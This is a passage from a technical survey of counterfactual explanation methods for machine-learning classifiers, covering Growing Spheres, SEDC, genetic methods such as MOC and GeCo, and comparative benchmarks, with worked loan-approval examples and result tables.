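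Step 4 tries to restore the income first, because that change is smaller on the common scale. With an income of 30 and a debt of 7.0, the score is about −0.4 and the bank refuses, so the method stops and keeps both changes. Cutting the debt to 5 would have been enough by itself, and it is also better by the method's own measure, where lower is better. With γ = 1, the value in Laugel and colleagues' experiments, that measure is 2.78 for the two-feature answer and 2 for the debt of 5.

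More samples wouldn't help, because the smallest valid change to a single feature has a distance of 1, so any closer counterfactual has to change both features. A less thorough search might do better by luck. If it returned an income of 31 and a debt of 4.8, step 4 could restore the income and leave a valid counterfactual with one change and a scaled distance of 1.04. A more reliable fix would be to continue the search after a failed restoration, lowering only the debt until the bank approves.

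### News articles and handwritten digits

Laugel and colleagues tested Growing Spheres on 39,644 articles from the website Mashable. A random forest used 58 numerical features to predict whether an article would get more than 1,400 shares. The forest predicted that "The White House is Looking for a Few Good Coders" would not. The counterfactual changed two features. The least popular article it referenced would need 2,016 more shares, and the most popular articles with the same keywords would need 913 more on average. Across 11,893 test articles, no counterfactual changed more than 17 features, and 80% changed nine or fewer.

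The second test used 784-pixel images of the digits 8 and 9. No counterfactual changed more than 62 pixels. In the published examples, many of the changed pixels open or close the lower loop that distinguishes an 8 from a 9, but others have no obvious meaning. The altered images don't look like proper digits, and a person would probably still read one altered 9 as a 9.

Laugel and colleagues don't count this as a failure, because their aim is to show what the classifier responds to, whether or not its response is right. That aim suits auditing a classifier better than advising an applicant. The experiments don't compare Growing Spheres with other methods or report how far its answers were from the optimum, so they mainly show that step 4 removes many unnecessary changes.

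### The price of random samples

Every sample requires a query to the model. The news experiment drew 10,000 points per layer with η = 0.001, so reaching a boundary at a distance of 0.1 would take about 100 layers and a million queries. *ACE* considers a bank that uses another company's model and may have to pay for each query. Its method fits a probabilistic surrogate to the results of earlier queries and uses it to choose the most promising next one. In tests on several datasets, it needed significantly fewer queries than existing methods.

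Extra features make blind sampling much harder. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and 1 unit from the query instance, and the search samples points 1.5 units away. With two features, about 27% of the points lie beyond the boundary. With 20 features, the share is about 1 in 2,100, and with 58, as in the news data, it is roughly 1 in 240 million. With many features, almost every random direction runs nearly parallel to the boundary, so the search has to go much further out to find a point beyond it. Real models can be easier to search because their boundaries may surround the query instance on several sides. Still, Growing Spheres uses a failed point only as a reason to keep searching, whereas population-based methods build new candidates from their best earlier ones.

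Because the sampling is random, two runs also seldom return the same point. For our applicant the difference would be small, because every thorough run ends near the same place. But someone almost equally close to two separate parts of the boundary could get quite different advice from each run.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) treats such variation as a way to manipulate explanations. Its experiment ran DiCE on a random forest with different random seeds for the model and the search, with and without a ban on changing sensitive features. Over 200 runs, a new seed could alter the results as much as the ban did, and sometimes more. A company that wanted to hide its model's reliance on a sensitive feature might therefore only need to rerun the search until it found a convenient explanation. Growing Spheres is open to the same abuse unless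 the company fixes the seed in advance or discloses every run.

The sphere search is still useful as a component of other methods. BetaRCE, one of the robust methods discussed earlier, can start with an existing counterfactual and apply the same shrinking and growing steps, but it accepts only points that are both valid and robust (*Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change*, 2024).

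### Approval in places without data

A search that doesn't use real data can end in an isolated region that the model approves only because of a quirk. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual *justified* if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example without crossing the decision boundary. On the loan formula, every counterfactual is justified, because all approved points lie on one side of a straight line. A random forest, however, may approve a small isolated region that contains no customers, and a counterfactual there would not be justified.

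To see how common such islands are, Laugel and colleagues sampled many points around each query instance, out to the nearest correctly classified example of the other class. They then grouped neighbouring points with the same decision and checked whether each group connected to a training example. Between 29% and 81% of instances had unjustified counterfactuals nearby, depending on the dataset and model. The highest figure came from data on reoffending.

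They then applied three methods to the riskiest instances, those for which more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Between 63% and 94% of Growing Spheres' answers were justified. A version of LORE that returned examples instead of rules did better on all five combinations of dataset and model, with 70% to 100% of its answers justified. Laugel and colleagues suggest that methods that don't require the smallest Euclidean distance are more likely to get past these islands. These figures cover only the riskiest instances, so the failure rate across all instances should be lower.

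A companion paper, *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019), argues more generally that methods without access to data risk producing counterfactuals that are unstable or unconnected to real examples. Checking the counterfactuals against training data would help, but Growing Spheres is designed for users who don't have that data.

### Removing words until the class changes

Text has far more features than the loan or news data because each word in the vocabulary is a feature. But a document contains only a tiny fraction of the vocabulary, and removing a word always sets its feature to zero, so a search only has to choose which words to remove. Martens and Provost use this in SEDC (Search for Explanations for Document Classification), described in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*. They define an explanation as a set of words whose removal changes the document's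 class, where removing only some of them would not.

SEDC is a best-first search that needs the model's score as well as its decision. It first removes each word separately and records the score. It then takes the set of removed words that has moved the score furthest towards the other class and tries adding each remaining word to that set. By default, it repeats this step up to 30 times.

Suppose a filter blocks web pages with a score above 0. The score starts at −34, and the filter adds 30 for "casino", 20 for "bonus", 20 for "win" and 5 for "free". A page with all four words scores 41. Removing "casino" lowers the score most, to 11, so SEDC expands that set first:

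| Words removed | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| casino, bonus | −9 | explanation |
| casino, win | −9 | explanation |
| casino, free | 6 | still blocked |

The third set now has the lowest score of those still blocked. But adding "bonus" or "win" to it would only lengthen an explanation SEDC has already found, so the pruning rule excludes both. The search then goes back to "bonus", tries adding "win", and eventually finds a third explanation: "bonus", "win" and "free".

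Martens and Provost prove that, for linear models like this one, the first explanation SEDC finds is as short as possible. SEDC removes words in order of how much they add to the score. If it has to remove the top two words, removing any single word would not have been enough, because no word adds more than the top one.

### Explaining blocked pages

Martens and Provost tested SEDC on a problem from online advertising, where companies don't want their ads to appear on pages with adult content. The data contained 25,706 pages and 73,730 different words. Global explanations worked badly. A surrogate decision tree with 327 nodes matched the classifier on only 87% of pages, and even the 2,000 words with the highest weights weren't enough to explain half of the blocked pages. SEDC did much better with explanations of at most 30 words:

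| | Linear model | Nonlinear model |
|---|---|---|
| Pages explained | 84% | 82% |
| Average length of the shortest explanation | 15.1 words | 11.1 words |
| Average time to the first explanation | 3 s | 169 s |

The nonlinear model was slow because each query took longer, not because the search followed more unsuccessful paths. Most of the unexplained pages probably contained too much evidence of adult content for 30 removals to be enough. SEDC explained 90% of the pages that the linear model had blocked by mistake, compared with 76% of those it had blocked correctly, which is convenient because people most want mistakes explained.

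On 20,000 newsgroup posts in seven broad categories, explanations were much shorter, with averages between 1.8 and 3.3 words. The classifier put one medical post about organ donation in the category that includes atheism, and removing only the word "atheist" changed that. For the advertising data, the explanations also exposed pages that people had mislabelled. These examples show how a developer could use SEDC to improve a model, but Martens and Provost didn't test whether the explanations improved anyone's judgement.

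The number of queries depends on the length of the document, not on the size of the vocabulary. If a page has 100 different words and the search never backtracks, finding a ten-word explanation takes 955 queries. Testing every set of ten words would take about 17 trillion. For nonlinear models, Martens and Provost note that backtracking can make the number of queries grow exponentially in the worst case.

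### When removal is the wrong change

SEDC depends on removal being meaningful. In the loan example, removing a feature would mean setting it to zero. Removing the applicant's debt gets her approved but reduces the debt more than necessary, and removing her income makes no sense. The method suits data in which each feature records whether something is present or absent, such as the pages a person has visited or the businesses a customer has paid.

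SEDC can explain why the filter blocked a page, but not always why it let one through. Martens and Provost ran the search on 46 adult pages that the filter had missed, and found innocent words, such as "blog" and "policy", that had outweighed the suspicious ones. But if a page has no suspicious words, removing others can't get it blocked.

For nonlinear models, the first explanation SEDC finds may be much longer than necessary. Suppose another filter blocks pages that score above 10. It adds 10 points if a page contains "casino" or "poker", with no extra points for having both, and 1 point for each of ten weaker words. A page with all twelve words scores 20. Removing "casino" and "poker" together would unblock it, but removing either one alone leaves the score at 20, so SEDC removes the ten weaker words instead. Those ten words meet the definition of an explanation, because removing only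 nine of them isn't enough, but they make an explanation five times as long as the shortest one.

Swapping three of the weaker words for "casino" and "poker" would reveal the problem. Martens and Provost tried swaps of this kind, replacing up to five words with one fewer. The swaps shortened fewer than 1% of the explanations, by one word each, and took up to two hours per explanation. The simple search therefore seems to have missed few shorter explanations on their data, although they skipped the swaps whenever there were more than 5,000 combinations to check.

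## Evolving a population of candidates: MOC and GeCo

Unlike Growing Spheres, a *genetic algorithm* keeps a population of candidates and builds new ones from the best so far. *Crossover* combines feature values from two candidates, *mutation* changes some values at random, and *selection* keeps the candidates with the best *fitness* scores. These steps repeat for many generations.

Suppose the population for our loan applicant includes an income of 30 with a debt of 7, and an income of 36 with a debt of 10. The bank refuses both. Crossover can combine the income from the second with the debt from the first, giving 36 and 7. The bank approves this candidate, which is at a scaled distance of 1.35 from the applicant. If a mutation then lowers the income to 34, the bank still approves and the distance falls to 1.1. None of these steps needs a gradient, so the procedure works for any model and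 for tables that mix numbers with categories. LORE uses a genetic algorithm to produce training data for its tree, whereas MOC and GeCo take their counterfactuals directly from the population.

### CERTIFAI: closeness as the only goal

*CERTIFAI* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2019) is an early method of this kind. It starts with random points that already get the desired decision, and defines a candidate's fitness as 1 divided by its distance from the query instance. After each round of crossover and mutation, it discards every candidate that doesn't get the desired decision. It would therefore discard both parents in the loan example, although they could be combined into a good answer.

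Selecting counterfactuals by distance alone can also produce absurd advice. For one person at risk of diabetes, CERTIFAI suggested lowering body mass index from 35.3 to 10.1. When Sharma and colleagues limited the range of each feature, it suggested lowering glucose instead. The fitness function also doesn't reward changing fewer features, so a later modification caps the number of changes (*Generating Counterfactual Explanations Using Cardinality Constraints* (2024)).

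Sharma and colleagues also use the method to audit models. They run the search twice, once with race fixed and once with race free to change, and treat a closer counterfactual in the second run as evidence of unfairness. For one person, the fitness rose from 0.63 to 0.87 when race could change. Because the search is random, it can also find a closer counterfactual by luck, so an auditor should repeat both runs before drawing a conclusion.

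### Four objectives and no weights

A method that cares about more than distance usually combines its goals in a weighted sum, as DiCE does. Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, keep the goals separate. Their method, MOC, minimises four quantities:

1. the gap between the predicted probability and the desired range, which is zero once the prediction is inside the range
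2. the distance to the query instance
3. the number of changed features
4. the distance to the nearest real example

One candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on all four objectives and better on at least one. Here are five candidates for the loan, with scaled cost as the distance and a desired probability of at least 0.5:

| Income, debt | Gap in probability | Scaled cost | Features changed | Distance to nearest real customer |
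|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 30, 4 | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 34, 4 (A) | 0 | 1.7 | 2 | 0 |
| 30, 3 | 0 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 39, 10 (D) | 0.025 | 1.125 | 1 | 0 |

None of the first three dominates another, because a smaller change always leaves the applicant further from a real customer. A debt of 3 requires a larger change than a debt of 4 and is less realistic, so MOC can drop it without knowing what the applicant values. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the *Pareto set*. This set also includes every debt between 4 and 5, so it is infinite and MOC can only return a sample.

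MOC adapts NSGA-II, a standard algorithm for problems with several objectives. It sorts the population into fronts. The first contains the candidates that no other candidate dominates, the second those that only candidates in the first front dominate, and so on. Selection favours earlier fronts and, within a front, candidates that differ from the rest in their objective values and features. This keeps a dozen candidates with slightly different debts from displacing one with a higher income. MOC also randomly resets some features to their original values to limit the number of changes.

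Two further modifications use knowledge of the model and the data. Candidates in the first population differ from the query instance mostly in the features that have the largest effect on this person's prediction, and mutation draws values that are typical given the person's other features. In Dandl and colleagues' tests, using both modifications brought the counterfactuals closer to the query instance and to the real data, but also increased the number of changed features.

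### Why the set contains refusals

The last row of the table is customer D, whom the bank refused. Getting the loan is only one of the four objectives that determine dominance, and no candidate dominates D because every approved candidate either requires more change to the applicant's record or lies further from the data. The applicant's unchanged record also belongs to the Pareto set, since no other candidate is at distance zero from it.

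MOC can push candidates that miss the target into the last fronts, but some can still remain in its results. Dandl and colleagues used it to explain a prediction for a 22-year-old woman who wanted to borrow 5,951 over 48 months. A support vector machine had predicted only a 41% chance that she was a good credit risk. Of the 136 candidates MOC returned, only 82 reached 50%. All 82 shortened the loan, and 86% reduced the amount. Dandl and colleagues suggest that such agreement can make a user more confident that a feature matters. However, the candidates were bred from the same small population, so they are not independent evidence.

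Doyle-Finch and Freitas (2025), in *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation*, rank the objectives instead. Their version compares two candidates on validity first, and moves on to the next objective only if their scores are within 0.01 of each other. A debt of 5 would then beat D on validity alone. Across 15 combinations of dataset and model, about 94% of its answers were valid, compared with about 45% of MOC's, and it did about as well as MOC on the other three objectives.

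That gap makes the harm to users look larger than it is, because they can filter out MOC's invalid answers without any new queries. The bigger problem is that MOC wastes search effort producing them. Ranking the objectives also has a drawback, because someone must decide whether distance or the number of changes comes second. Doyle-Finch and Freitas tried both orders because neither was clearly right. Their version also returns only one answer per run.

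### MOC against other methods

Dandl and colleagues compared MOC with three other methods on ten datasets, allowing each method at most ten counterfactuals per decision. *Coverage* is the share of a method's valid counterfactuals that at least one MOC counterfactual dominates. Recourse is an integer-programming method for linear models. The last column pools the counterfactuals from all datasets.

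| Method | Datasets | Coverage by dataset | Pooled coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 10 | 100% on all | 100% of 349 |
| Recourse | 6 | 31% to 100% | 61% of 206 |
| Feature tweaking | 9 | 20% to 100% | 76% of 66 |

The result against DiCE is striking, but the test compares the methods on the four objectives MOC optimises, and DiCE doesn't try to stay near real examples. Recourse held up better because its answers were often closer to the query instance. Dandl and colleagues write that MOC dominated all of feature tweaking's counterfactuals on every dataset but two, yet their figures show this for only two datasets, which had five of its counterfactuals between them. Coverage also measures only how often MOC dominated the other methods' counterfactuals, so it doesn't show how often they dominated MOC's.

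NICE came closer to MOC in a later comparison in *counterfactuals*, which MOC's developers also wrote. They extended NICE to return several answers and measured *hypervolume*, roughly how much of the space of possible objective values a set of answers dominates. MOC scored highest overall, with NICE close behind. MOC's answers changed fewer features, while NICE's were nearer to real data. The extended NICE was faster than MOC on data with few features, but took about 17 times as long on data with 100 features.

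### GeCo: begin with one change

*GeCo* (Schleich, Geng and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that a useful counterfactual changes only a few features, so its first generation consists of copies of the query instance with a single change each. In later generations, mutation adds one more change to a candidate, and crossover combines the changes of two candidates. By default, GeCo keeps the best 100 candidates and stops when the top five all get the desired decision and no new candidate displaces them.

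An approved candidate's score is its distance from the query instance, on a scale from 0 to 1, and lower is better. A refused candidate's score is its distance plus 1 plus its probability of refusal. Every approved candidate therefore ranks above every refused one, but unlike in CERTIFAI, refused candidates can stay in the population and contribute to better ones.

GeCo takes its values from a database, which here holds the four reference customers. Its first generation can lower the applicant's debt to 4 or raise her income to 34, 35, 39 or 45. Of these changes, only lowering her debt to 4 or raising her income to 45 gets her the loan, and the debt change is smaller, at 1.2. GeCo can't suggest the ideal debt of 5 because no customer has it. Unlike NICE, it isn't limited to the values of one neighbour.

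Rules written in PLAF, GeCo's rule language, limit what may change. A rule can fix gender, let age only increase, or require that age rise by at least four years if education rises. The last rule addresses the most common kind of infeasible advice on education in DiCE's experiments. GeCo repairs a new candidate that breaks a rule, for example by raising the age, instead of discarding it. Users can also group features so that GeCo copies only combinations that occur in the data. Grouping the two education columns in the Adult dataset prevents the contradictory records that NICE can produce. An expert still has to write the rules, although Schleich and colleagues hope to derive some of them from databases automatically.

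### Where GeCo's speed comes from

GeCo examines tens of thousands of candidates, most of which share nearly all their values with the query instance. It stores only the changed values, which reduced the population's storage by a factor of 3 to 60. It can also simplify the model before querying it. If a group of candidates differs from the query instance only in age, the results of a decision tree's tests on other features are already known, so GeCo works them out once and keeps only the tests on age. Together, the two techniques made GeCo up to about five times faster. But the second needs the model's code, and it slowed down the larger of two neural networks.

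GeCo took under 300 milliseconds on average to explain a decision made by a decision tree, across 5,000 decisions from each of two datasets, Credit and Adult. The table compares GeCo with three other methods. The first two rows count changed features on Credit, and the last row counts them on Adult.

| Other method | Model explained | GeCo's speed | Features changed: GeCo / other |
|---|---|---|---|
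| MACE | decision tree | 20 times faster | 1.27 / 3.39 |
| CERTIFAI (reimplemented) | decision tree | 5.6 times faster | 1.27 / 3.15 |
| DiCE | neural network | 15.5 times slower | 1.8 / over 5 |

GeCo also found closer answers than MACE on average, even though MACE is an exact solver. This is likely because MACE stops at a chosen precision, here 0.001, and can leave small unnecessary changes in its answer. For one person in the Adult data, GeCo raised capital gains to $4,787, while MACE raised them to $4,826 and added a capital loss of $20.

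Neither speed comparison is a good guide to how GeCo compares with current alternatives. Genetic search is unnecessary for a single decision tree, because the exact answer can be found from its leaves. Schleich and colleagues used a tree because MACE took half an hour on average for random forests, but newer exact solvers such as CPCF are far faster. The version of DiCE they tested generates answers in one pass through a variational autoencoder, rather than by the gradient search that Mothilal and colleagues describe. The case for GeCo is strongest when no exact solver can handle the model or when the user can only query it.

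### What the flexibility costs

A genetic search can optimise any quality that a program can measure. Doyle-Finch and Freitas, for example, reward advice that still works if the applicant goes beyond the suggested change. A model might approve an income of £50,000 but refuse £55,000, so they push each changed feature further in the same direction, in about ten steps, and check whether the model still approves. *EvoMorph* (2026) evolves whole waveforms from an optical pulse sensor, balancing three objectives.

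Evolving candidates takes many queries to the model. With its default settings of 20 candidates for 175 generations, MOC evaluates about 3,500 candidates per explanation. GeCo explored between 15,300 and 62,800 on average, depending on the dataset. CERTIFAI used up to 150,000 on the diabetes data (populations of 500 for 300 generations) and up to 30 million on images of digits.

Even with more queries, the search can miss the best counterfactual. Schleich and colleagues tested GeCo on artificial classifiers whose optimal counterfactuals they knew. GeCo always found a valid counterfactual, even when all 12 features had to change, but it sometimes missed the optimum. Where changing one feature was enough, it changed 1.7 on average. Sampling five times as many values narrowed the gap in distance and took about twice as long in the hardest case. The search is also random, so one run of MOC might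 produce a counterfactual that cuts the applicant's debt to 4.2 and the next might cut it to 4.7.

Dandl and colleagues used up to 3,000 runs of MOC to tune its population size and its rates of crossover and mutation. Users can adopt these settings, but the tuning covered only models with two classes. GeCo does need weights, because its distance combines the number of changes, their average size and the largest one. When the number of changes had a substantial weight, GeCo always returned a single change on the Credit and Adult data, even where several smaller changes might have suited the person better.

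MOC postpones weighing the objectives until after the search. Before she decides, the applicant can see what she would have to give up on the other objectives to get a more realistic answer, which a weighted loss never shows. But she may face 82 options, and Dandl and colleagues leave open how people should choose among them. They offer plots that summarise the set, which suit an analyst better than a loan applicant. A program could choose instead, as Stępka and colleagues propose, although its choice may not reflect her priorities. If the bank chooses, it can pick whichever of the 82 makes its model look best.

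## How the families compare in benchmarks

Most comparisons come from papers that introduced one of the competing methods. Guidotti's survey introduces no new method, and its benchmark covers all four families.

### Guidotti's test of all four families

Guidotti trained a random forest and a neural network on each of four datasets: Adult (income), Compas (reoffending), FICO (home loans) and German credit. He explained 100 decisions by each model, varied the number of counterfactuals he asked for, and averaged the results over all datasets and models.

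| Family | Methods tested |
|---|---|
| Optimisation | DiCE, CEM, CEGP, Wachter and colleagues' method, CEML (a toolbox) |
| Heuristic search | Growing Spheres |
| Instance-based | nearest unlike neighbour, Keane and Smyth's method |
| Decision-tree | TBCE |

He also ran a random search and a brute-force search that changes only one or two features. He took the optimisation methods from public software libraries and ran them with default or recommended settings. He programmed the other methods in the table himself.

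The optimisation methods differed most in whether they found any counterfactuals. CEM, CEGP and the method of Wachter and colleagues often failed to find any, while DiCE and Keane and Smyth's method returned at least 80% of the counterfactuals requested. Growing Spheres and the nearest-neighbour search returned almost all of them. TBCE with a tree of at most four levels returned fewer than half when more than 15 were requested, probably because such a tree has at most 16 leaves and TBCE takes one example from each.

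When CEGP and the method of Wachter et al. did find counterfactuals, these were closer to the query instance than those from the other library methods. Among the methods that Guidotti programmed, Growing Spheres found the closest counterfactuals, though it changed more features than brute force did.

CEM, CEGP and Wachter and colleagues' method also had the most plausible counterfactuals, measured by distance to the nearest known example. Guidotti attributes this to their returning a single counterfactual, which is less likely to be an outlier than a whole set. Another possibility is that these methods failed on the difficult inputs, so their averages cover only the easy ones. Keane and Smyth's method, which Guidotti plotted with the library methods that returned sets, had the most plausible counterfactuals in that group.

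The benchmark's design favours Guidotti's own programs on actionability. He built them to leave fixed features unchanged, so all their counterfactuals did. DiCE also lets users specify fixed features, but it still changed some of them in his German credit example.

The instance-based methods differed in stability. Keane and Smyth's method gave the least consistent answers to similar people. One might expect this from the earlier loan example, where two nearly identical applicants had different nearest neighbours. When Guidotti repeated the search for the same person, DiCE was the least stable of the library methods. Among the methods he programmed himself, Growing Spheres and the random search were also unstable.

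Guidotti concludes that optimisation methods are typically ten to a hundred times slower than the others. All the library methods except brute force took over a minute on average, but so did Keane and Smyth's instance-based method. The full nearest-neighbour search took over 20 seconds.

He advises trying endogenous methods first, because they balanced similarity, diversity and plausibility best, though they didn't excel at any one of them. This advice is sensible for a bank that has suitable data and can show applicants values from other people's records. It is weaker for anyone who needs stable answers or the smallest possible change.

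### Earlier evidence: 22 datasets and a check for realism

Mazzine and Martens (2021), in *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data*, ran ten algorithms with default settings on 22 datasets. Eight datasets had only categorical features, nine had only numerical features and five had both. They trained a neural network with one hidden layer on each dataset and explained 3,925 decisions in total.

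The benchmark measured how many counterfactuals were valid and how many of those were also realistic. A realistic counterfactual has exactly one value for each category and keeps every number within the range seen in the data. Related features must also be consistent. In the breast cancer data, for example, a cell's area must equal π times its radius squared.

CADEX, which follows a neural network's gradient while limiting how many features change, found valid counterfactuals for 90% of the decisions and realistic ones for 66%, the best result on both measures. No other algorithm found realistic ones for more than 33%. Of the valid counterfactuals Growing Spheres found, 77% failed the realism check, compared with 56% for SEDC, 48% for DiCE and 17% for LORE.

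The check also explains why Growing Spheres seemed to find such close counterfactuals, with an average Euclidean distance of 0.75 compared with 4.3 for CADEX. On the purely categorical datasets its average was 0.48, but changing a yes/no feature moves the input by 1, and swapping one category for another moves it by √2, or about 1.41. More than half of its answers must therefore have stopped partway between categories, such as 0.3 of the way from "single" to "married".

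As in NICE's experiments, a method that finds no counterfactual for a decision gets the worst rank on every measure. On the mixed datasets, CADEX found realistic counterfactuals for 597 of 1,000 decisions, at an average distance of 11.25, while SEDC found 114, at an average of 2.19. CADEX's counterfactuals were about five times as far away, but it ranked first for distance because it found them for more decisions.

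Mazzine and Martens concluded that no algorithm is best overall, and they trained decision trees to predict which would suit a given problem. One tree selects SEDC for changing few features when a categorical dataset has at least 45 columns, the network has more than ten hidden neurons, and over 80% of the data belong to the same class as the case being explained. Such specific rules may not carry over to new datasets, but they are more useful to a practitioner than a single overall ranking.

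### CARLA: unnecessary and forbidden changes

Pawelczyk and colleagues used CARLA to compare 11 methods on three datasets, with a logistic regression and a neural network as black boxes. One of their measures counts *redundant* changes, which the method could undo one at a time without losing the desired decision. On the loan model, matching customer A involves one redundant change, because the applicant would still get the loan if her income stayed at 30.

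The table shows six of the methods on the Adult data with the neural network. Forbidden changes are those to age, sex or race.

| Method | Success | Nearest neighbours with the desired decision | Redundant changes | Forbidden changes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 50% | 23% | 4.45 | 0.83 | 15.72 s |
| CEM | 100% | 26% | 3.96 | 0.66 | 1.10 s |
| DiCE | 100% | 71% | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.13 s |
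| REVISE | 100% | 20% | 8.65 | 1.33 | 8.33 s |
| Growing Spheres | 100% | 30% | 3.77 | 0.09 | 0.01 s |
| FACE (k nearest neighbours) | 100% | 60% | 5.11 | 1.41 | 4.31 s |

The first four methods all belong to the optimisation family, but their results span almost the whole range on most measures. Results depend as much on the black box as on the method. With the logistic regression, Wachter and colleagues' method succeeded every time and took 0.03 seconds.

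Pawelczyk and colleagues report that the version of FACE with a distance limit did best among the methods that account for correlated features, measured by the share of neighbours with the desired decision. But it came first in only one of the four combinations of dataset and model in their main results. The measure is also not very informative for the Give Me Some Credit data, where 93% of people belong to the favourable class. Almost any typical customer would have mostly approved neighbours, so scores of 98% to 100% are less impressive than they look.

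### CEL: more methods under one protocol

In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the differences in data preparation and models that make studies hard to compare. Their library contains 14 methods and 18 datasets, 13 for classification and five for predicting numbers. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four.

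Their main comparison covers seven methods that explain individual decisions, on seven classification datasets, averaged over a logistic regression and a small neural network:

- CADEX found the closest counterfactuals, followed by PPCEF and C-CHVAE, but it was less reliably valid on datasets that mix numbers and categories.
- PPCEF and C-CHVAE combined consistent validity with the highest estimated data density.
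- DiCE changed the smallest share of features, followed by CEGP and CADEX.
- SACE, a case-based method that the library attributes to Keane and Smyth, gave much more distant answers than the rest.
- Average times ran from 11.7 seconds for C-CHVAE to 474.4 seconds for CEGP. The library's example code explains a whole test set in one call, so these times may cover many explanations.

SACE's distance fits what NICE's experiments showed about real neighbours, but one method is thin evidence about a whole family.

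The paper's conclusion doesn't fully match these results. In it, Furman and colleagues credit SACE with the closest fit to the data, but PPCEF and C-CHVAE have the highest densities in the results section. They may have meant another measure, such as the local outlier factor. They also report that Wachter and colleagues' method was the fastest, at under a second, but that method isn't among the seven plotted, and its only time in the results section is 7.4 seconds, on the regression datasets. The results section is safer to rely on because each claim there refers to a particular comparison.

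On those regression datasets, the task was to raise a prediction by 20% of the target's range. Wachter and colleagues' method was about nine times as fast as CEARM, a method designed for regression, and its counterfactuals were more plausible. Furman and colleagues recommend Wachter and colleagues' method, but both methods missed the requested value by an average of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about half of the requested change.

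CEL also tests methods that apply one rule to everyone or one to each group. AReS, which applies the same change to everyone, succeeded for only 17% of people on the Adult dataset. GLOBE-CE varies the size of the change from person to person, but not its direction, and succeeded almost every time. GLANCE did about as well with a separate rule for each group, though its rules moved people at the edge of a group into regions with little data.

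### Why these results don't rank the families

The benchmarks often disagree about the same method:

- Mazzine and Martens found Growing Spheres far closer to the query instance than CADEX. In Stępka and colleagues' tests on Adult, it was about 14 times as far away (2.87 against 0.20).
- DiCE returned identical answers in repeated runs for Mazzine and Martens, but was the least stable library method in Guidotti's test.
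- DiCE changed fewer than two features on average in Stępka and colleagues' tests, but many in Guidotti's German credit example.
- DiCE took under 0.3 seconds per explanation in CARLA and over a minute in Guidotti's benchmark.
- The nearest-neighbour search took over 20 seconds in Guidotti's benchmark and 4 milliseconds in Brughmans and colleagues' experiments.

The last gap is a factor of at least 5,000 for essentially one pass through the data. Differences in software, hardware and the number of answers requested can evidently outweigh any difference between families. A fixed random seed could make a random method look perfectly stable. Default settings chosen for images or for one small dataset may also suit another dataset badly.

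The benchmarks also cover the families unequally. Decision-tree methods have one entry in Guidotti's benchmark (TBCE) and one in Mazzine and Martens' (LORE), and none in CARLA or among the methods that CEL uses to explain individual decisions. If TBCE does badly, the cause could be its use of a surrogate tree, the way it picks an example from each leaf, or Guidotti's code. Optimisation has enough entries to compare methods within the family, and in CARLA they differed about as much as methods from different families.

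Some measures favour methods designed for the same goal. CEL estimates plausibility with a normalising flow, the same kind of model that PPCEF uses, and Furman helped develop PPCEF. C-CHVAE's high density is more informative because C-CHVAE relies on a different data model. An unaltered real record gets a perfect score, by definition, on distance to the nearest known example. The benchmark in *counterfactuals* counts each method's non-dominated answers, which favours methods such as MOC that return large sets.

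Benchmarks exclude whole groups of methods through their choice of black-box model. CEL's published comparisons use only linear models and small neural networks, and CARLA's use a logistic regression and a small network. Neither set can include feature tweaking, FOCUS or the exact solvers for tree ensembles, although banks often use such ensembles for tabular data. Guidotti included random forests but averaged their results with those of the neural networks, so a method that works well on only one of the two model types looks mediocre on both.

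A few results recur across the benchmarks. For example, Wachter and colleagues' method often found no counterfactual in Guidotti's benchmark, succeeded for half of the people in CARLA's test on Adult with a neural network, and covered 37% to 67% of cases in Stępka and colleagues' tests. Anyone using a standard implementation on data with many categories should expect it to find no counterfactual for some cases. For most other questions, the benchmarks are more useful for drawing up a shortlist of methods to test on one's own model than for choosing a family.

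### Running many methods and keeping one answer

Since no method performs best everywhere, Stępka and colleagues run nine of them and select one answer. The nine include DiCE, CADEX, FACE and Growing Spheres, but no decision-tree method. The procedure first removes answers that are invalid or change fixed features. It then removes any that another answer dominates, in the sense used for MOC, on proximity, average distance to the nearest real examples, and discriminative power.

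For one person in the Adult data, the nine methods produced 82 counterfactuals. Three filters removed 5 that were invalid, 18 that changed race, sex or native country, and 46 that were dominated, which left 13. On average, the dominance filter removed 83% of the counterfactuals that reached it, and the three filters together removed 88% of the total.

To choose among the rest, the procedure imagines an *ideal point* that combines the best value found on each criterion, and picks the answer closest to it. Take the four loan candidates from the first section, judged by scaled cost and distance to the nearest customer. None dominates another. The ideal point has a cost of 1.00 and a distance of 0. After rescaling both criteria to run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), the distances to the ideal point are:

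| Income, debt | Two criteria | With discriminative power added |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 32, 6 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 40, 10 | 0.40 | 1.08 |
| 34, 4 (A) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With two criteria, the procedure recommends an income of 40. The third column adds discriminative power, based here on only the nearest customer. The income of 40 then becomes the worst choice because its nearest customer, D, was refused, and the procedure instead recommends an income of 32 with a debt of 6. The user sets no weights, but someone still has to choose the criteria, and that choice can change the recommendation.

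Stępka and colleagues tested the procedure on neural networks for four datasets and ranked every method on seven measures. The table shows the version that uses Manhattan distance (the sum of the differences) to the ideal point.

| | German | Adult | Compas | FICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank, ensemble | 1.86 | 1.86 | 2.00 | 2.57 |
| Average rank, best single method | 2.71 (Growing Spheres) | 3.00 (DiCE) | 3.00 (DiCE) | 2.71 (CEM) |
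| Discriminative power, ensemble | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Discriminative power, DiCE | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Features changed, ensemble | 6.06 | 3.34 | 2.40 | 7.33 |
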